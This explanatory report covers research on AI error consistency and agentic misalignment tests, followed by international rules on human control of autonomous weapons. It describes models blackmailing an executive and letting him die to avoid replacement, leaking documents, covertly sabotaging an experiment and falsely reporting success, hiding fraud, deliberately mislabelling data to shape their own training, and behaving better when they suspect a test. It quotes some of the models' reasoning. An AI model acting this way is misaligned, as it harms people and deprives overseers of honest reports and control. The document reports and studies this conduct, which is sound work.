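| Fails every question at random 10 per cent of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

The first two systems have the same accuracy, but they need different repairs. The first repeats its wrong answers when asked again. If the second is choosing between two options, the more common of 25 independent answers would be right about 85 per cent of the time.

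When errors are random, error-incoherence equals accuracy, so it rises as the system improves. The third system is much more dependable than the second and has lower variance, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has dropped proportionally more. Error-incoherence describes only the errors a system makes, so a high value doesn't mean that the system behaves erratically overall.

### What the researchers tested

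The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download. All of them can write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question or attempts at each task.

Two tests, GPQA on difficult science and MMLU on general knowledge, used multiple-choice questions. Models answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. In a third test, SWE-bench, models tried to fix 500 real software problems. The researchers recorded which of each project's automated checks the model's code passed, so an attempt could be partly right.

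The researchers also used questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Sonnet 4's answer to one question about being disconnected switched between the two options in almost every sample. They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

Finally, they trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. This is a toy version of pursuing a goal, with the advantage that the researchers know exactly where the goal is. A model has bias if it reliably heads for the wrong point, and variance if it ends up somewhere different on each run.

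### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder questions

On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the answers with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence.

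That comparison removes most of the effect of difficulty but leaves another possible explanation. On some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one or two options plausible, while a long argument can support any of the options. Longer answers would then vary more because of how people wrote the questions, even if longer reasoning did not make the model less stable.

The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy. In the toy task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

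The paper also includes the results of Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, in which one group of people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. The list included AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Eleven people's impressions of such a varied list are weak evidence about how future AI will fail.

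Two remedies reduced the inconsistency. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved its accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini worked better, because variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged while bias stayed the same. But an agent can't average repeated attempts at an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

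### The prediction of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues concluded from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. They illustrate this with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

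They reason that small deviations build up over a long task unless something corrects them. If one wrong step ruins the task, an agent with an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each step right will complete a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time. They also argue that language models are not naturally optimisers, meaning systems that steadily push towards one outcome. Developers have to train them both to optimise and to pursue the right goal, and nobody knows which of these will be more robust.

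The prediction leaves out bad goals that developers accidentally reward, so it is narrower than the example suggests. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They think their tasks involved almost none of the second, but they worry that it could come to dominate as models become more capable. A very capable model could therefore become consistent in pursuing a badly chosen reward.

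### What the measure misses

The paper drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model hardly ever makes a mistake, but it scores as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance.

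The researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They revised the paper and the accompanying article to make clear that they had measured only the consistency of errors. But they still argued that if a model's rare failures are inconsistent, separate copies of it are less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal.

A more serious problem is that exam questions reveal little about a model's goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry may have learned something false. According to the forum post, the toy task has the same problem, because small models miss the target through lack of ability, not because they are pursuing another one. The measure counts both kinds of failure as bias. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal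 about open-ended or hidden goals.

They replied to the critics that scheming would show up as bias, since a scheming model would consistently produce an outcome people did not want. This is correct if the test includes a situation where the model acts on its scheme. A model that answers chemistry questions honestly while waiting for a chance to do something else would show no such bias.

Rare but consistent failures also barely affect the measure. Suppose a model errs at random 10 per cent of the time on each of 999 questions and always gets one other question wrong. Its error-incoherence is 0.89, compared with 0.90 without that question. If that question is whether to shut down an overheating reactor, the 0.01 difference matters more than the rest of the score. Asking a second copy of the model would not help, because every copy would fail in the same way.

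Another limitation is the age of the models tested. Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, and companies have since released several generations of much stronger models. The study's most consistent finding, that errors scatter more as reasoning gets longer, may still hold, but researchers would have to repeat the measurements on newer models to know.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) challenge the analysis more directly in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the study's raw data. They also found cases where the study's own measure gives counterintuitive results.

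This can happen partly because the main results for multiple-choice questions use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, instead of the squared differences in the worked example above. The Kullback–Leibler version averages the logarithms of the probabilities. If a model gives a single letter each time, the average assigns almost all the probability to its most common answer. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time therefore has almost no bias, and its error-incoherence is above 0.99, compared with 0.6 under squared differences. So a model can appear far more incoherent when it goes from usually wrong to usually right on a question. Hägele and colleagues reduced the problem for the leading models by asking them for probabilities instead of single letters, and they found similar patterns with squared differences.

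Graham and colleagues also question whether varying answers show confusion. A model may interpret an ambiguous question differently on different runs, or choose at random because it has no preference. In an earlier experiment, models sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. The sabotage largely disappeared when other researchers told the models that accepting shutdown took priority over the task.

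To reduce both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that had clear answers or high stakes. They put each one to a model 20 times, and another model sorted the replies into positions that contradicted each other. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and each took a single position in all 20 replies on between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from the questions, but it does not prove that the models are coherent, because the test is deliberately hard to fail.

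Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned did much worse. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Another had learned facts about Adolf Hitler's life and sometimes claimed to be him, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" Researchers use such models as stand-ins for a coherent misaligned AI, and these results suggest some of them are poor ones.

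### Blackmail in a simulated company

Researchers can look for a wrong goal by giving a model a reason to do harm and seeing whether its behaviour changes when they take the reason away. Anthropic did this in *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study that tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the experiments.

Each model worked as an email agent that had access to a company's messages and could send emails without approval. In some versions it had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The model read that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind about the replacement.

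In another scenario, the company had turned away from the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that the model would not be replaced if it refused and would gain nothing for itself by leaking them. All 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time, at rates ranging from 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99 or 100 per cent for several others.

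In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. An automatic call for help went through the model, which could cancel it and let him die. The models cancelled the call in about 60 per cent of runs on average, and only Sonnet 3.7 never did.

Fortune (2025) gives the blackmail rates for five leading models, and Salib gives two of the rates for the lethal scenario.

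| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the call for help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | Not given |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | Not given |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | Not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

In their written reasoning, the models often described the harm as a means to an end. GPT-4.5 wrote that the best strategic move was to "leverage Kyle's sensitive personal situation". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that stopping the alert was severe but would guarantee that Kyle could not carry out the replacement. Salib, a law professor, thinks any court would call such statements evidence of intent if a human had made them. He means "intent" only in the looser, behavioural sense.

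The control runs are better evidence than these stated reasons. When the researchers removed the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked documents, in one run out of 100. If the models had just been confused by a crowded inbox, they should have made some of the same mistakes in those runs. Error is an unlikely explanation because the harm depended on the motive.

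If "no blackmail" is treated as the right answer, a model that blackmails in 96 per cent of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.04, which is close to perfectly consistent. If better training cut that rate to 10 per cent, the value would rise to 0.9 and the model's failures would look like random accidents, even though the remaining blackmail emails could be just as carefully planned. Consistency between runs is therefore a poor guide to how purposefully a model acts in any one run.

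### Was the setting too contrived?

Anthropic called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". The researchers deliberately left the models with few options besides accepting replacement or causing harm. Salib points out that many of the models would probably have tried persuasion if the emails had not suggested it was hopeless. The rates therefore do not predict how often an AI agent would blackmail someone in a real office.

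Some critics went further and argued that the behaviour was not misaligned. In their view, a model that recognises a scene as fiction, written to encourage blackmail as strongly as possible, may simply be continuing the story, in which case the experiment tests how well the model can follow a plot.

One critic rewrote the blackmail scenario to resemble an ordinary switch from Claude Opus 4 to a competitor's model, with more professional colleagues and less urgency. In this version, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in one of 30 runs, but in about half of the runs it still tried to undermine the switch, sometimes by telling other employees about the affair.

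The critic then deleted a line telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The self-preserving behaviour disappeared in ten runs of one version, but deleting the same line from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. The samples are small, but they suggest that a single sentence can sometimes account for much of the apparent motive.

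Anthropic's researchers replied that they had been looking for an existence proof. The company had trained its models not to do such things even in strange situations, so one clear failure was enough to show that the training had gaps. They added that models may also treat ordinary work as fiction, so believing a situation was fictional would be a poor excuse for a harmful act.

The study was also meant to persuade. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to make the risk feel real. The researchers therefore had an incentive to look for dramatic failures. This does not undermine the control runs, but it is another reason not to treat the rates as forecasts.

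Anthropic's later research gives the critics partial support. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the relevant safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, with almost no examples of a model using tools by itself. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and defaulted to acting like the AI characters in their training text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

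As in the simulated nuclear crises, a model can imitate and plan at the same time, so its blackmail can be purposeful without coming from a goal that it carries from one task to the next. A threat is just as harmful to the person who receives it when the motive came from fiction, but the source of the motive affects the remedy. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles they wanted Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

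### Newer models and knowing misconduct

The Jerusalem Post reported that newer Claude models, beginning with Haiku 4.5 in 2025, no longer blackmail anyone in Anthropic's test. This result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained them on thousands of artificial dilemmas similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike that training.

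One set of experiments shows how training on a test can hide a problem. Training on examples of an AI turning down similar temptations cut harmful behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding explanations of why the AI refused cut it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a human faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced the same improvement. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader safety test, which suggests it had learned something more general than how to pass the original one.

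Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To try to establish whether a model had made an ordinary mistake or had understood that it was acting against its instructions, they compared its written reasoning, the alternatives it had and what it did in slightly different versions of the same situation.

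In one scenario, an AI research agent objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to describe its own inner states. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, then reported that everything had gone normally. It disclosed the change only after a colleague asked direct questions. In its reasoning, it had written that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, and that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly".

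Among the 11 other models that faced this scenario, only Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention, and only once. Many of them interfered without permission but told the team. Each model had only 20 runs, so one that concealed nothing in those runs could still have a true concealment rate of up to about 16 per cent.

Another scenario involved a founder hiding a suspicious payment from his investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records to conceal evidence in 13 of 20 runs. In another run it recognised the problem and refused to send a misleading notice, and in another it warned the investors without the founder's knowledge. This variation looks like the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured. But the model was following a clear plan when it warned the investors, so a system can act purposefully within each run even if its behaviour varies between runs.

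A model that helped to hide the payment may have done so because it failed to recognise the fraud. In the main example, Lynch and colleagues found no statement that GPT-5.5 knew it was covering something up. The model had read enough to work this out, so its behaviour resembles negligence more than intent.

The clearest evidence of knowing misconduct comes from an experiment by Lynch and colleagues that changed one sentence. They showed models records in which another AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. Each model had to label whether that AI had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

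In the standard version, the prompt stated that developers would use "non-compliant" labels to train future models out of such refusals. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 judgements. In a reversed version, where an honest label would protect the refusals, the model's error rate fell to 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. The records and correct labels were the same in both versions, so carelessness or random error cannot explain the change. The models also sometimes wrote that they were choosing the label because of its consequences.

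Some of the wrong labels came from a loosely worded rule. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels in the standard version fell to 6.7 per cent, although it declined to give a usable label in most of its other answers. When the researchers kept the original rule but offered an official way to decline, Claude models still gave the wrong label in 4.4 to 26.7 per cent of cases. Models from other companies were much less affected, but the researchers had selected refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so other models might misapply the rule in favour of other causes.

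### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. In the original study, Anthropic asked models to consider, before acting, whether they were in a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was in a test, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

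A gap that large can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model blackmails in 55 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and 6.5 per cent when it does. If it suspects a test in 20 per cent of runs, its measured rate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 6.5, or about 45 per cent. A newer model with the same tendencies that suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs would have a measured rate of about 11 per cent. Its rate would be about a quarter of the older model's only because it suspects tests more often.

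Salib takes the gap as evidence that models would behave worse in real use. That is plausible, but the model sorted its own runs, so the runs it judged real may have differed in other ways. For instance, a model that was already reasoning towards blackmail might have been more likely to conclude that the threat was real.

A later experiment avoids this problem by intervening inside the model. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Suppressing that activity could also disturb other things, so the effect of suspicion alone is uncertain. But the result suggests that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Its blackmail rate was still far below Opus 4's 96 per cent.

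Suspecting a test does not always make models behave better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that most often hid its sabotage, also wrote most often that it might be in a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. In the 2026 break-ins, believing that nothing was real gave models a reason to continue. Suspicion probably has different effects because a model that expects an examiner to grade its ethics becomes more careful, while one that thinks it is in a hacking game believes it is harming no one.

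A model's reasoning does not always reveal whether it recognised a test. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned a test, but they acknowledge that a model can recognise one without saying so. They want researchers to build fixed versions of these scenarios so that everyone can compare models on the same terms. However, newer models may learn about published tests from their training data. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two older models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail study.

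## Rules for human control of lethal and critical decisions

Good test results cannot guarantee good behaviour in use, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Many governments therefore want people to keep control of the most serious decisions, however well a machine performs. Four texts dominate the debate about human control.

| Text | Legal force | What it requires of people | Main protection |
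|---|---|---|---|
| UN experts' elements on autonomous weapons (2026) | None so far | Enough control and judgement to keep the weapon's use lawful | Error |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Error, and tampering by outsiders |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | A political promise | A human decision before any use | A launch by a machine |
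| Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law that does not yet apply | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | Error and foreseeable misuse |

None of them offers much protection against a person who holds formal authority and wants the harm.

### What the UN draft would require

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and later set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft, defined such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this definition if a person set the target's parameters in advance.

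By this definition, Patriot in automatic mode was arguably an autonomous weapon, although people had written its criteria. Lavender and Maven were not, because they proposed targets that people then chose to attack. The chatbot that misread a Chinese ship's cargo was not one either. The draft would therefore not have covered most of the recent military cases in which AI's role is disputed.

For the weapons it covered, the draft prohibited any that nobody could use lawfully, and any use whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and said a human in a responsible chain of command should make the legal assessment. It said states should limit what types of target the weapon can attack, where and for how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. They should also prevent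 it from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during an operation, and be able to switch it off in time or have it disable itself.

These rules mainly protect against error. A cap on attacks limits the harm even when nobody understands why a weapon is going wrong, because a battery with permission for three shots cannot fire a fourth. The draft also banned attacks on civilians, as the law of war already does, but it left investigations to the states themselves, so a government that killed civilians intentionally would be investigating its own crime.

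The prohibitions were absolute, but the measures for human control were only things that states "should" do. *CCW Report*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes how the chair moved the passage on judgement and control from the part restating existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. The move made the passage look more like a new obligation, which some states did not want.

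The experts adopted a changed version by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), The Washington Post found that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that the two countries also removed references to ethical considerations and to "predictable" and "reliable" operation. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen.

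The most important loss was the review requirement. Predictability and reliability protect against malfunctions, but a reviewer can also refuse to approve an attack that someone wants for bad reasons.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, records very different opinions of the result. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, called it monumental. Austria's delegate said it was well below expectations because a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law of war but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. In another session the United Nations transcribed, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create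 no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

If Russia and Turkey are right, the text does not require any army to change what it does. Its value is that every member state, including those most opposed to a treaty, has now accepted that human control is needed.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The UN General Assembly passed resolutions backing international action on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, where all members vote before the full Assembly's final vote, called for negotiations on an instrument by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus,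 North Korea and Israel.

Such votes are not binding, and parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, so a single state can block what 163 states want. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a year of negotiations on a binding protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for this part of the conference, proposed two years.

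In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the wording changed through the final night. By Friday afternoon, the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. It later became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome.

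The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

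Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it in another forum, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. An autonomous weapons treaty without them might still make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not restrain the countries with the largest programmes. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia, so even states that join such a ban may abandon it when they feel threatened.

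### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy does not forbid fully autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot, although many people believe it does.

Most of the directive is about preventing what it calls unintended engagements. Armed forces must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for more input. Its display must make clear to operators what they must do and what the system will do. The directive also requires protection against tampering and hacking, which guards against deliberate misuse by outsiders. It addresses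 deliberate misuse by its own side mainly by requiring people to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an urgent military need. One exemption covers human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. Missile defence systems such as Patriot fit that description. The speed of missiles is a good reason for the exemption, but the exemption removes the strictest check from the kind of weapon that killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

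The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to autonomous systems that are not weapons. A planning system like Maven or a chatbot that helps write intelligence reports can therefore influence a lethal decision without being subject to the directive.

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It accuses America's competitors of showing "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but its public text sets no standard for when a human must approve an attack.

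US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that enemies could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents that make the United States lose access to foreign bases. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The deadline passed in early September, and the government had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to the Xinhua article.

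The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has set deadlines for it in December.

### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, urges states to preserve such control. The term has no agreed definition, but most definitions require a person to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to predict what it will do, and to be able to intervene.

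The United States prefers the term "judgment". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. In its view, human judgment can consist of a decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

Suppose a commander sends armed drones to destroy tanks in an uninhabited ten-kilometre square over six hours, and the drones lose radio contact after one hour. The commander knew the area, chose the target type and set a time limit. Those decisions could satisfy the American standard, but they would not satisfy a strict version of meaningful human control, because for five hours nobody could recall the drones if a family drove a tractor into the square.

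Critics of "meaningful human control" fear that it would rule out missile defences that work too fast for a person, which the American standard of "appropriate" human judgement would permit. However, an army could describe almost any arrangement as appropriate. "Meaningful" is also vague, but it at least requires asking what the person could have known and changed. The experts' phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" combined the two standards, so both camps could accept it without settling their disagreement.

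### The decision to launch a nuclear weapon

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had made this commitment together. It is a political statement with no means of verification, and Russia was not part of it.

The commitment protects against a machine that launches by itself, whether through a fault or in pursuit of its own goal. It covers only the final decision, but the nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all arose earlier in the process. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep humans involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. If China and Russia also agreed to include "informing", the promise would cover AI that interprets warnings or advises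 leaders.

Human control does not protect against a leader who wants a nuclear war. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Rules that require two officers to act together stop a rogue subordinate, but they do not let the officers decide whether to carry out a valid order.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

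Article 14 aims to reduce risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so it covers some intentional harm as well as error. Its strictest provision applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. A second person makes both honest mistakes and deliberate false matches less likely, provided neither reviewer simply copies the other.

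The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because national security remains the responsibility of the member states and international law is better suited to regulating weapons. The Geneva talks have produced no binding rules on autonomy, so European armies have only the general law of war and their own policies to follow.

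The Act also does not cover simple automation. Article 14 would not apply to a European copy of Robodebt, because people wrote its rule by hand. The EU's data protection law might apply instead, since it restricts decisions with legal effects that a computer makes alone.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported that month.

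### A ban, existing law or better machines

Some arguments for a ban on autonomous weapons would hold even if the weapons worked perfectly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a decision to kill should belong to someone who can appreciate what a life is worth. Critics reply that people killed by mines or artillery shells get no such consideration, and that an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender gave none either. Humans can kill just as thoughtlessly, but that is a poor reason to give up the chance that a person will consider the value of a life.

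Another argument for a ban concerns responsibility. *Statement on Box V* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, argues that accountability requires meaningful human control. Without such control, a thoroughly tested weapon could kill a family in a way nobody could have foreseen, and there might be no one to convict. Unforeseeable accidents with ordinary weapons also leave nobody guilty, so autonomous weapons create a new gap in responsibility only when the machine makes a choice that a court would convict a soldier for making.

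The fear of abuse is the argument most directly about intent. A government that wants to fire on its own people has to find soldiers willing to do it. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Obedient machines would remove that check. But the weapons convention applies to armed conflict, so a protocol under it would not clearly cover a government that used such machines against protesters.

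The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon and holds states and people, not machines, responsible. Russia's delegate also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. A new treaty might rule out defensive systems that save lives. It would also be hard to enforce, because a drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that does not. An inspector would have to examine the software, which the drone's owner could change soon after.

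These are good objections to a badly written ban, but a less convincing defence of the present law, which is unclear even when humans choose the target. After the strike on the school in Minab, lawyers disagreed about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In den Bosch told Reuters in March, in a report ThePrint published, that some states want new rules to close such gaps in accountability.

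The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that machines could behave better than soldiers. A robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them. An uncrewed battery could have waited, risking only equipment.

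Arkin himself supported a moratorium until such machines could meet the standard. Even then, better accuracy might not mean fewer wrongful attacks. If soldiers attack the wrong person in 2 per cent of 1,000 attacks, they make 20 mistakes. A machine that is wrong half as often would make 30 if its low cost led the army to attack three times as often. A machine without fear or anger will also carry out a vengeful policy as readily as a humane one.

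### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Disagreement over who sets the limits led to a legal fight in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement giving the company's reasons.

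His objections to autonomous weapons depended on the current state of the technology, although many people took them as a principled stand. His main reason was that current AI is not reliable enough. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable. He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist.

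He objected to mass domestic surveillance for a different reason, calling it incompatible with democratic values and saying the law had not caught up with what AI can do. A more reliable model would make such surveillance more effective, so this objection grows stronger as the technology improves.

Amodei had also raised the danger of abuse before the dispute, worrying in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a government could turn autonomous weapons against its own people. His February statement did not give this as the reason for refusing.

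The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. When Anthropic refused to yield, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence work. The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against that policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observers largely see this policy as a response to the dispute.

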